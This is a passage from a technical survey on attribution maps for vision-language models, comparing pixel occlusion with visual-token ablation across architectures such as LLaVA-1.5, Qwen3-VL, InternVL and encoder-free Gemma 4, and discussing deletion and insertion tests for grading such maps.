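Knockout for all text after the image, from layer $L$ onwards, affects the answer in the same way as deleting every visual token after layer $L$, provided the remaining tokens keep their position numbers. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) deleted the visual tokens at different depths in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL. Early deletion did fairly little damage to single-token multiple-choice answers but much more to captions, which came close to the originals only when the visual tokens stayed until the later layers. On another benchmark, asking for written reasoning before the answer made early deletion more harmful.

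This happens because a short answer needs only one decision, while a caption needs different visual content for different words, such as those about the toothpaste and the cat. The model generates each word at a new position, which starts with no information from the image. Once the image is removed from the upper layers, each new position can get the content it needs only in the lower layers.

But the measurements are also biased towards short answers. Ghosh and colleagues scored captions by their similarity to the full model's caption, so harmless rewording counts as damage, and one changed word can alter the rest of the sentence. On multiple-choice questions, a model can be right by chance. Scoring the original caption word by word, with the preceding words fixed, would separate the loss of image content from changes caused by earlier words.

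The measurements may also explain a conflict with Kaduri and colleagues, who found that the image hardly matters to InternVL2-76B's output after layer 40, about halfway through, even for full descriptions. Letting text read the image only in layers 20 to 40 gave F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.81, about the same as no knockout. The intervention is equivalent, so the difference must come from the models or the scoring. Changes of wording can lower a similarity score without affecting an object count, and an 80-layer model has many more layers in its first half.

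The visual tokens change little in the upper layers. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced the image states at one layer with those from an earlier layer, captions kept nearly the same meaning. The upper layers may therefore matter for captions because text positions still read from the image there, even though processing the image further adds little. The required depth also depends on training. After Ghosh and colleagues trained the shortened models to imitate the full ones, captions recovered well at most depths, but exact answers about charts recovered less.

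### Detours through other visual tokens

All the knockouts of text positions still let a visual token pass its content to visual tokens later in the sequence, where the text can read it. In *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) deliberately keep this route open by hiding selected visual tokens from the text but not from other visual tokens. Pruning hides them from both.

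In LLaVA-1.5 7B, hiding the 90% of visual tokens that received the least attention from text had little effect on three benchmarks. Hiding the 10% with the most attention cut the score on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, by more than half. The least-attended 90% may still have contributed by passing their content to the tokens that stayed visible. Pruning them at the input would show how much they supplied.

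Hiding certain tokens even improved the answers. Liu and colleagues rank tokens by how evenly the text's attention to them is spread across the layers, and hide those with the most even spread, which tend to lie on the background. This raised accuracy on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, from 55.6% to 60.5%, while hiding random tokens gave 55.7%. Hiding tokens adds no image content, so reading some of the hidden tokens must have been pushing the model towards wrong answers. Those tokens would have negative totals in the contribution matrix.

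The causal mask makes this detour uneven across the image. An object at the top left is followed by hundreds of visual tokens that could pass on its content, while one at the bottom right is followed by almost none. Knocking out text positions should therefore understate the importance of objects near the top. Pasting the same object at the top and bottom of otherwise identical photographs would be a simple test.

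## What changes in models with merged tokens, several image views or no vision encoder?

In LLaVA-1.5, each patch has one visual token, which enters the language model once, so a pixel map and a token map share a 24 × 24 grid. Most current models differ from this in at least one way, so removing the same region from the pixels and from the tokens takes more care.

### Merged tokens

InternVL-3.5 and Qwen3-VL merge each 2 × 2 block of encoder outputs into one visual token, so the language model processes a quarter as many tokens. The arithmetic for a 448 × 448 pixel image is as follows.

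| Model | Patch side | Patches | Visual tokens | Area per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No merging, with LLaVA-1.5's patch size | 14 pixels | 1,024 | 1,024 | 14 × 14 pixels |
| InternVL-3.5 | 14 pixels | 1,024 | 256 | 28 × 28 pixels |
| Qwen3-VL | 16 pixels | 784 | 196 | 32 × 32 pixels |

Gemma 3 merges more heavily, with each token representing 16 patches. It resizes every image to 896 × 896 pixels and averages the 4,096 patch vectors into 256 tokens (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026).

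In Qwen3-VL, occlusion can still hide a single 16-pixel patch, but ablation removes at least a 32-pixel square. A 40-pixel-square object touches at least four tokens, so ablating it removes more than two and a half times its area. The contribution matrix for the 448-pixel image now has 196 rows and 784 columns. Comparing the two maps is best done by occluding whole 32-pixel blocks. Adding up the drops for a block's four patches is not a good substitute, because neighbouring patches are often redundant. Replacing single encoder outputs just before the merging step could give a finer token map.

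Qwen3-VL also allows occlusion without any fill. *PixelPrune* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) drops blocks of pixels before the encoder to increase speed, and the remaining patches keep their original coordinates. An average document page in its tests has over 14,000 patches and about 3,600 visual tokens, and much of the page is blank. The method removes only blocks identical to the one predicted from their neighbours. The model stayed competitive on documents without retraining, but it got worse at pointing to the right place on screenshots. Gaps alone can therefore disturb answers about position, even when the missing blocks held nothing new.

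### A thumbnail and tiles

InternVL-3.5 cuts a large image into tiles of 448 × 448 pixels and also shrinks the whole image to a thumbnail of that size, so every part of the image appears twice. An image of 1,344 × 896 pixels, for example, makes six tiles. With the thumbnail, the language model receives 7 × 256 = 1,792 visual tokens. Each thumbnail token covers 84 × 56 pixels of the original image, the same area as six tile tokens.

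An object covered before the model splits the image disappears from both views. Token ablation can remove it from one view at a time. Schaumlöffel and colleagues did this with the same photographs and average token as in their main experiment.

| Object tokens replaced in InternVL-3.5 | Localization | Points lost | Classification | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | – | 83.3% | – |
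| Thumbnail only | 36.2% | 36.4 | 73.8% | 9.5 |
| Tiles only | 62.9% | 9.7 | 76.7% | 6.6 |
| Both | 11.3% | 61.4 | 33.2% | 50.1 |

The thumbnail matters far more for bounding boxes, presumably because it is the only view that shows the whole image in one grid. Either view is usually enough for naming the object. The losses from removing the object from each view separately add up to 16.1 points, compared with 50.1 when it is removed from both at once. The photograph with two dogs shows the same pattern, and a map that ablated the views one at a time would make both look unimportant.

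Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the views work in synergy and aren't redundant. This conclusion fits the results for small objects better than it fits the averages. For small objects, removing the thumbnail's tokens lowered localization by 64.8 points, and removing the tiles' tokens lowered it by 54.3. These drops add up to more than 100, so some boxes must have needed both views. For large objects, ablating the tiles raised localization by 6.5 points. The figures for small objects probably come from few photographs, though. "Small" means a box under 1,024 square pixels, but the researchers had discarded objects that filled less than 0.4% of the image. If they measured boxes in the original photographs, only images under 256,000 pixels could contribute, and a typical COCO photograph has about 307,000.

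The encoder processes each tile separately, so it can't spread information from one tile to another. In the six-tile example, an object that lies inside one tile can leave traces only in that tile's 256 tokens and the thumbnail's 256. The other 1,280 tokens can't contain anything about the object when they enter the language model. Ablating some of them would therefore measure the effect of losing context or disturbing the model, not the effect of removing information about the object.

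One could also use pixel occlusion to test the views separately, by covering the object only in the thumbnail after the image is split. This would also remove any information about the object that the encoder would otherwise copy to the thumbnail's other positions. Comparing the result with ablation of the thumbnail's object tokens would show how much information had spread to those positions.

### Features that enter more than once

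In Qwen3-VL, replacing a visual token at the input doesn't remove everything the encoder supplies for that position. According to the Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model takes features from three levels of the vision encoder, converts each with its own merger, and adds them to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. The method is called DeepStack. If $u_i^{(\ell)}$ is the state at visual position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $d_i^{(\ell)}$ is the extra feature vector for that position, then

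$$u_i^{(\ell)} \leftarrow u_i^{(\ell)} + d_i^{(\ell)} \qquad \text{for } \ell = 1, 2, 3$$

*Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) lists the encoder layers as 8, 16 and 24 in most sizes of the model, and 5, 11 and 17 in the two smallest. The injection points it lists match the Qwen team's account.

If we set the input token $h_i$ to zero, the first layer has no image content at position $i$ except what it can read from earlier positions. After that layer, the model adds $d_i^{(1)}$, which comes from the real image, and it later adds two more such vectors. The ablation therefore delays the patch's content by one layer and removes only the version from the end of the encoder.

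To measure how much this leaves, Du and colleagues removed the whole image from one entry or both. They used 1,838 questions about object attributes in roughly 1,000 GQA photographs. They tested Qwen3-VL, IBM's Granite Vision and the original DeepStack model, whose later entries carry a higher-resolution view of the image.

| At the input | At the later layers | Qwen3-VL 8B | Qwen3-VL 32B | Granite Vision | Original DeepStack |
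|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Image | 72.5% | 72.8% | 73.3% | 79.5% |
| Image | Zeros | 72.2% | 71.9% | 51.6% | 77.9% |
| Zeros | Image | 54.5% | 67.6% | 11.7% | 76.1% |
| Average | Image | 50.5% | 65.4% | 69.8% | 29.4% |
| Zeros | Zeros | 31.6% | 43.2% | 1.0% | 11.5% |
| Average | Average | 43.1% | 43.3% | 42.3% | 10.4% |

In the 8B model, the image adds 41 points over zeros everywhere, and zeroing only the input keeps 23 of those points (56%). In the 32B model, zeroing only the input keeps 83% of the gain. With average features instead of zeros, the shares are 25% and 75%, so the choice of replacement makes a large difference for the smaller model. In Granite Vision, zeros at the input ruin most answers while averages do little harm, and the reverse is true in the original DeepStack model, so no single replacement value is neutral for all four models.

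The later features look dispensable in Qwen3-VL as long as the input is intact, since zeroing them lowers the score by less than one point. A test with conflicting images also suggests this. Du and colleagues recoloured a red object blue and used the recoloured version for either the input tokens or the later features, but not both. In the 8B model, changing the object's input tokens switched 81 of 124 answers to blue, and changing the later features switched none. In the original DeepStack model, 80 of 128 answers matched the later features instead.

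But the later features have more influence when the input is degraded. In the 32B model, later features with the wrong stripe direction changed 20% of answers about an object's stripes when the input was sharp, and 81% when it was slightly blurred. The blur alone caused no errors. Ablating the input may similarly make the model use a backup. The contribution matrix can't represent this because its entries are additive.

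To make a token map of Qwen3-VL, one should therefore replace a position's features at all four entries, or drop the position together with its later features. Occlusion changes all four sets of features automatically, because they all come from the altered image. Lan and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B lost only about 3 points when they dropped 75% of its visual tokens, but this result would mean much less if the dropped tokens' later features had somehow stayed in place.

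### Query tokens and cross-attention

Some models, including BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, use a small transformer called a Q-Former between the encoder and the language model, as Jahagirdar, Bousselham and colleagues note in *When LLaVA Meets Objects* (2026). The Q-Former starts from a fixed number of learned vectors, called queries, each of which can attend to every encoder output. The language model receives the results as visual tokens, instead of a grid of patch vectors. The same query might collect information about colours in one photograph and the text of a sign in another, so its score can't be mapped to a particular patch of the image.

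Ablation still gives each query token a score $T_k$. Turning these scores into a map of the image takes a further step, for instance spreading each score over the positions that the query attended to:

$$M_i = \sum_k T_k\, \alpha_{ki}$$

where $\alpha_{ki}$ is the weight that query $k$ gives to encoder position $i$. Suppose two queries score 0.6 and 0.2 on an image with three positions. The first splits its attention evenly between positions 1 and 2, and the second between positions 2 and 3. The map is then (0.3, 0.4, 0.1), with its peak at position 2, because both queries read it. But the important query may have taken its evidence entirely from position 1, since attention weights don't show what content was passed on. And these are positions in the encoder's output, which have already mixed, so even a correct $M_i$ wouldn't say which pixels the evidence came from.

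Other attribution methods use a similar step. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç et al., 2026) lists DAAM, which adds up cross-attention maps in image generators, and CheferCAM, which passes relevance back through attention maps and their gradients. Occlusion avoids the problem because it scores image regions directly, regardless of what the tokens represent.

Some designs are intermediate. According to Du and colleagues, four of Granite Vision's later entries use queries that each belong to a window of 8 × 8 encoder positions. Each query has a rough location but can draw on all 64 positions in its window. Jahagirdar and colleagues' model, Mask-LLaVA, has three kinds of tokens: 36 averages over blocks of patches, one class token for the whole image and 101 tokens for outlined regions. One can paint a region token's score over its outlined region, but these regions overlap, so a pixel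 can receive several scores. The class token's score has no particular place on the map.

In cross-attention designs, the language model reads the image through attention layers instead of having visual tokens in its own input sequence. If the image vectors keep their grid, a token map can use the same grid. Masking a position in every cross-attention layer removes it. T5Gemma 2 complicates this because its language model has its own encoder, in which image and text positions can all attend to each other. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* explains that every block of the decoder, the part that writes the answer, then reads the final encoder states. Ablating a visual token before this encoder is different from ablating its state afterwards, because the encoder may already have copied the token's information into the states of the question's words.

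### Models without a vision encoder

Gemma 4 12B has no vision encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how it cuts the image into patches of 48 × 48 pixels and converts each one with a single matrix multiplication. It then adds a position embedding and rescales the result (LN). For the pixels $x_i$ of patch $i$ and position embedding $p_i$, the visual token is

$$h_i = \mathrm{LN}(W x_i + p_i)$$

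The formula for $h_i$ includes no other patch, so if occlusion fills patch $i$ with $b$, only $h_i$ changes, and it becomes $\mathrm{LN}(W b + p_i)$. Ablation that replaces $h_i$ with this vector gives the language model the same input, so the occlusion and ablation maps are identical. If ablation uses zeros or an average token instead, the maps can differ, but only because of the replacement.

Inkling-Small, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, uses patches of 40 × 40 pixels and a four-layer MLP, which still processes each patch separately. Fuyu and EVE were early models of this kind, and *From Pixels to Words* (2026) extends the approach to several images and video with the NEO-ov model.

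Patches still mix, but in the language model. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained matched models with and without an encoder. Without one, the vectors at visual positions changed much more in the early layers. This doesn't show that patches exchange information, since feed-forward steps change vectors too. Better evidence is that letting patches attend to each other in both directions, instead of only backwards, helped slightly on image-text data, and helped more as training compute grew.

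Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) looked for the end of this stage in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*. They paired 797 photographs with a matching caption, wrong captions or no caption, and compared the states at the visual positions. In Gemma 4 12B, these positions can attend to the text because it comes before the image. Their states hardly depended on the text until layer 12 of 48, after which the states under different caption conditions quickly became less similar. The first quarter of the network therefore behaves much like a separate vision encoder. Replacing a visual state after layer 12 is roughly comparable to ablating a token at LLaVA-1.5's input, and the result could differ from occlusion for the same reasons.

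There seem to be no published region maps for these models yet. The closest work, *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026), alters the whole image. It compares how well models predict text about a document when given the real image, a version with its 32-pixel squares shuffled, or plain grey. The measure is the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of each text token. Shuffling raised the loss by 0.53 to 0.76 in Gemma 4 12B, by 0.65 to 0.82 in recent models with an encoder, and by 0.19 in LLaVA-1.5. A rise of 0.7 means that the probability the model gives the right token falls by about half, on a geometric average. Gemma 4 12B therefore clearly uses the arrangement of the page, but these results don't show which parts of it.

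A model like this would suit a direct study of how the two maps differ. One could occlude a patch and record the state at its position after each layer, then rerun the intact image and substitute the recorded state at that position, one layer at a time. Substitution at the input must give the same score as occlusion. The layer at which the scores start to differ would show when the patch's evidence begins to reach the answer through other positions.

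## How can either map be tested?

A map can wrongly predict the effect of removing the pixels or tokens it ranks. Most maps score each place by removing it alone, although the answer may depend on several places together, and many faster methods estimate importance from attention or gradients without removing anything. The usual test removes places in the map's ranked order and tracks how fast the model's score for its answer falls. Because the test removes either pixels or tokens, a map can pass in one space and fail in the other.

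### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed the two curves that most papers now use. For the deletion curve:

1. Rank all places in the image by their value on the map, highest first.
2. Run the model on the intact image and record the probability of its answer.
3. Remove the top-ranked places and run the model again with the same answer.
4. Remove the next places as well, and continue until nothing is left.
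5. Plot the probability against the fraction removed and compute the area under the curve.

With $K$ equal steps and probabilities $f_0, \dots, f_K$, the area is

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{f_{k-1} + f_k}{2}$$

A good map gives a small area under the deletion curve, because the probability falls early. The insertion curve starts with everything hidden and restores the top-ranked places first, so a good map gives a large area under it.

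In an invented example, a photograph has four blocks, and the map ranks the dog's head first, then its body, the sofa and the wall.

| Curve | Start | Head | Body | Sofa | Wall | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, after removing each block in turn | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Insertion, after restoring each block in turn | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

For deletion, the averages of neighbouring values are 0.70, 0.35, 0.175 and 0.125, and a quarter of their sum is 0.34.

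*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that restoring the most important places gives the same picture as removing all the others. Insertion is therefore deletion in the opposite order. Here, a map that ranked the wall first and the head last would have a deletion area of 0.70.

This holds only if both curves use the same fill, and Petsiuk and colleagues chose different ones. They insert into a blurred image, because an oval region restored to a plain canvas can look like a balloon. They delete with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often work out what a small blurred region contained. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts from the real image, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary one. It also notes that deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones, so sharpness alone can make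 a method rank high on one curve and low on the other.

With long answers, the result also depends on which words are scored, because some words dilute the difference between the insertion and deletion areas. When Chen and colleagues tested EAGLE on LLaVA-1.5's answers to MMVP questions, the insertion and deletion areas were 0.80 and 0.75 over all words, but 0.69 and 0.50 over only the words whose score changed by more than 0.2 when the whole image was masked.

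Any removal can lower the score, since most models were not trained on images with missing parts. *EvalAttAI* (2023) therefore compares each curve with one for randomly chosen pixels. This control can show that a test is useless. Jain and colleagues graded four LIME maps (the network's own, two from other networks, and a random one) on a ResNet by blacking out the patches each map ranked highest. Predictions changed at about the same rate for all four. When they dropped patches from a vision transformer instead, predictions changed fastest with its own map and little with the random one.

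### Agreement with human masks

Deletion and insertion test faithfulness, meaning whether the highlighted places affect the answer. Another common test checks whether the map matches an object that people have outlined. Petsiuk and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a car on a road. If a classifier recognises the car partly from the road, a correct map also highlights the road, but a test based on a box drawn around the car counts this as an error.

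The two kinds of score can disagree. Chen and colleagues measured both for object words in LLaVA-1.5's captions. The last column gives how often the map's highest point lay inside the object's box, a test known as the pointing game.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Highest point in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM, based on gradients | 0.406 | 0.404 | 25% |
| Optimised mask | 0.409 | 0.381 | 66% |
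| EAGLE | 0.640 | 0.205 | 81% |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of 77 words, so the first method hit 19 boxes and the second hit 51, even though their insertion scores are almost equal. EAGLE leads on every metric, but its search directly rewards regions that score well on insertion and deletion, which partly explains its lead on those two.

A faithful map can also differ greatly from human attention. The optimised masks in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* scored better than three other methods on both curves for LLaVA-1.5. On a separate set of questions with records of where people looked, the masks' overlap with human attention was 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rank correlation was −0.20. Very small masks would by themselves reduce the overlap, but wouldn't obviously make the correlation negative.

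Human masks are even less suitable for testing token maps. If the language model uses evidence for a dog from a token at the sofa's position, the correct token map will not match the dog's outline.

### A token map with a pixel test

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores tokens but tests the image tokens by altering pixels. Its method, VTRACE, is for models that write out their reasoning before answering. In such models, an answer may depend on a patch only indirectly, through earlier words. In one of the paper's examples, evidence from an officer's cap reaches the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge".

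VTRACE first estimates how much each token contributes directly to each later one, using the language model's attention weights and values. It puts these estimates in a matrix $W$, rescaled so that the largest entry is 1, and adds up all the indirect routes:

$$R = W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots = (I - W)^{-1} - I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. $W^2$ covers routes through one intermediate token, $W^3$ covers routes through two, and so on. The sum is finite because tokens contribute only to later tokens. The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct contributions alone, and second when all routes were included.

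These scores describe what the language model does with its visual tokens, but Yuan and colleagues test them by blurring the image. They divide the ranked tokens into 20 groups and blur the matching regions one group at a time. After each step, they run the encoder again and measure the likelihood of the original response. With Qwen3-VL-8B on the MMStar questions, VTRACE had a deletion area of 0.352 and an insertion area of 0.600, compared with 0.384 and 0.563 for the best of seven other methods. It led on all six question sets.

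Testing in pixels has an advantage for Qwen3-VL, because blurring changes the image features at all four points where they enter the language model. But a correct token map scores poorly on this test when a token holds content from elsewhere in the image, because the map ranks rows of the contribution matrix (tokens) and blurring empties columns (image regions). Suppose the map ranks the sofa token first because the language model gets its information about the dog from that token. The test blurs the sofa but leaves the dog visible, so the encoder can put information about the dog in the sofa token again. The response then hardly changes, so the map gets a low score.

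VTRACE's good scores therefore suggest that many of its top tokens lie near the patches that supply their evidence. The scores don't show how VTRACE would rank against the other methods if the test removed tokens. Blurring may also weaken the test at the start, when only a twentieth of the image has changed, for the reason Petsiuk and colleagues gave against deleting with blur.

One step of VTRACE does operate in token space. To put image and text scores on a common scale, Yuan and colleagues replace all the image tokens, all the question's tokens, or both with a padding vector and compare how much damage each replacement does. The step multiplies every image score by the same factor, so it can't change how the image tokens rank, and the image-only results are the same with and without it.

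The areas depend only on that order, so different maps can get the same area. In the three-patch example where the language model weights all tokens equally, the pixel map is (1, 0, 0) and the token map is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Both rank patch 1 first, so pixel deletion gives both an area of 0.17. Yuan and colleagues also report a measure called Magnitude Aligned Scoring, which adds a penalty at each step for the gap between the remaining score and the remaining share of the map's total. With this penalty, the pixel map's area stays at 0.17 and the token map's rises to 0.40.

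### The case for small removals

Liang and colleagues draw full curves but report their numbers for small removals. Their method, ERCR, uses the logit lens to read a word's score from the state at each visual position. It averages the maps from three sizes of the image and subtracts the pattern they share with maps for earlier words. To test it, they took object words in captions of COCO photographs, kept the preceding words fixed, and hid the pixels the map ranked highest. The table gives the drop in the word's log-probability after hiding 10%, 20% and 30% of the pixels. CAM and TAM are two earlier methods that also read scores from the visual positions.

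| Model | CAM | TAM | ERCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.871 / 1.540 / 1.964 | 0.942 / 1.587 / 2.182 | 1.205 / 1.885 / 2.403 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 0.164 / 0.297 / 0.441 | 0.758 / 1.276 / 1.788 | 1.043 / 1.678 / 2.201 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.123 / 0.287 / 0.480 | 1.067 / 1.630 / 2.023 | 1.242 / 1.817 / 2.273 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.188 / 0.393 / 0.683 | 0.968 / 1.860 / 2.571 | 1.260 / 2.192 / 2.941 |

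A drop of 1.205 cuts the word's probability to 30% of its original value. ERCR also scored highest on insertion at every budget. On Qwen2-VL-2B, restoring the top 10% of pixels ranked by ERCR raised the log-probability by 2.209, compared with 2.000 for TAM. At 30%, the gains were nearly equal (2.825 and 2.792).

The test has no random control, but CAM serves as a rough one. On the InternVL models, hiding the 10% of pixels that CAM ranked highest lowered the log-probability by less than 0.2, so hiding 10% of the pixels can't by itself explain the larger drops for ERCR.

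Liang and colleagues justify the small budgets with a first-order approximation. For a small change $\delta$ to the image $I$, the score changes by about the gradient times the change:

$$s(I + \delta) \approx s(I) + \langle \nabla s(I), \delta \rangle$$

Large removals break this approximation. The score may already have reached its minimum, and the picture no longer resembles anything the model saw in training. Covert and colleagues' experiments support the second concern, since most ways of removing patches worked well with less than a quarter of them missing. The formula is a weaker argument for small removals, because completely replacing a tenth of the pixels isn't a small change in the sense it requires. The reasoning also applies only to deletion. Inserting 10% of the pixels leaves 90% of the image hidden, so a small budget makes the insertion test more artificial.

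Small deletion budgets separate methods well. ERCR's lead over TAM on Qwen2-VL-2B shrinks from 28% at the smallest budget to 10% at the largest, and also shrinks on the other three models. *Saliency-R1* (2026) reports the same pattern for another method on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. That method's deletion score on COCO captions was 5.46% below the next best with 5% of the pixels removed, and 2.57% below with 30% removed.

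### Evidence that exists twice

Deletion handles redundant evidence poorly, as Izadi and colleagues warn. In the photograph with two dogs, a map made by removing one region at a time scores both dogs at zero and may rank them below a patch of carpet with a slight effect. A deletion test keeps earlier regions hidden, so it eventually removes both dogs, but the curve stays flat until then. Small budgets make this worse. If each dog fills 10% of the picture, a 10% budget can't hide both, so even a perfect map produces almost no drop.

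Removing places in pairs solves the two-dog case. Let $A_i$ and $A_j$ be the drops from removing each place alone and $A_{ij}$ the drop from removing both. Then

$$A_{ij} - A_i - A_j$$

is 1 for the two dogs, because $A_{ij} = 1$ and the single drops are zero. It is −1 if both places are necessary, since removing either already causes the full drop. A score near zero means that the effects simply add up.

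The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of regions. A grid of 36 blocks has 630 pairs, and the 576 single patches of LLaVA-1.5 have 165,600. An image with three dogs would require triples, of which 36 blocks have 7,140. Pairs help even less in token space if many tokens hold copies of the same evidence. Removing all of an object's tokens and their neighbours takes only one run, but it requires guessing where the copies are.

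Cumulative removal is a compromise that takes less compute. *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) finds the most critical token for a classifier's prediction, discards it, and repeats this until the prediction changes, for example from "polyp" to "no polyp". If each round tries every remaining token, ten rounds on a 576-token grid take 5,715 runs. The method can still fail when two tokens are perfect copies of each other, because neither stands out in the first round.

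EAGLE reduces this problem by also testing which regions are sufficient by themselves, as either dog is. On Qwen2.5-VL 7B, searching only for necessary regions gave an insertion score of 0.618. Adding the sufficiency test raised it to 0.701 and left the deletion score almost unchanged (0.461 and 0.460).

### Grading both maps in both spaces

A fuller check would grade the pixel map and the token map by both pixel deletion and token deletion. The three-patch example shows the expected results when the language model detects a dog in patch 1 entirely from token 3. Each area below is relative to the intact score and averages over the possible orders of tied places.

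| Order of removal | Pixel deletion | Token deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel map | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Token map | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each map scores perfectly when tested in its own space and worse than random when tested in the other, so someone who tested in only one space would reject a correct map.

On LLaVA-1.5, the check could go as follows:

1. Make both maps on a grid of 36 blocks, with the same fixed answer and margin.
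2. Choose a pixel fill, and use the encoder's outputs for a fully covered image as the replacement tokens. Both kinds of deletion then start from the same intact input and end at the same fully covered one.
3. Remove three blocks at a time in each map's order, once as pixels and once as tokens.
4. Repeat this with ten random orders.
5. Move each map's highlighted region elsewhere in the image, keeping its shape and size, and remove it there.

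The last step is the equal-area control, which removes random blocks covering the same total area as the region the map highlights. The random blocks are scattered, while the highlighted region is usually connected, so removing it can hide a whole object. The size of each removed piece also matters. Jain and colleagues found that removing random superpixels harmed a vision transformer more than removing random patches, probably because the superpixels were larger.

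Each curve needs 11 runs of the language model between its shared endpoints, so the four main curves take 44 runs and the random orders take another 220.

| Result, compared with the controls | Likely meaning | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Each map does well only in its own space | The encoder has moved the evidence | Each map has picked up side effects of its own replacement |
| Both maps do well in both spaces | The evidence mostly stays near its source | The maps differ in size but rank the blocks alike |
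| The pixel map does better in both | The token map is unreliable, perhaps because single ablations missed copies | The replacement tokens disturb the language model |
| The token map does better in both | The pixel map is unreliable, perhaps because of its fill | Two objects in the image supply the same evidence |
| Neither map beats the controls in one space | Removal itself does most of the damage there | The evidence is too redundant for single removals to rank |

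Each map is made with the same kind of removal as one of its tests, so side effects of the removal can make the map look more accurate than it is. If black squares confuse the model in certain places, a map made with black squares will rank those places highly, and a deletion test with black squares will confirm the ranking. Using a different fill or different replacement tokens for the test than for the map would reduce this advantage.

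No published study appears to have run all four combinations of map and test. EAGLE and the optimised masks use pixel maps and pixel tests. VTRACE and ERCR take their scores from visual positions but also use pixel tests. The comparisons of gradient-selected tokens with object tokens amount to a single step of token deletion. The remaining combination, grading a pixel map by deleting tokens, seems to be untested.
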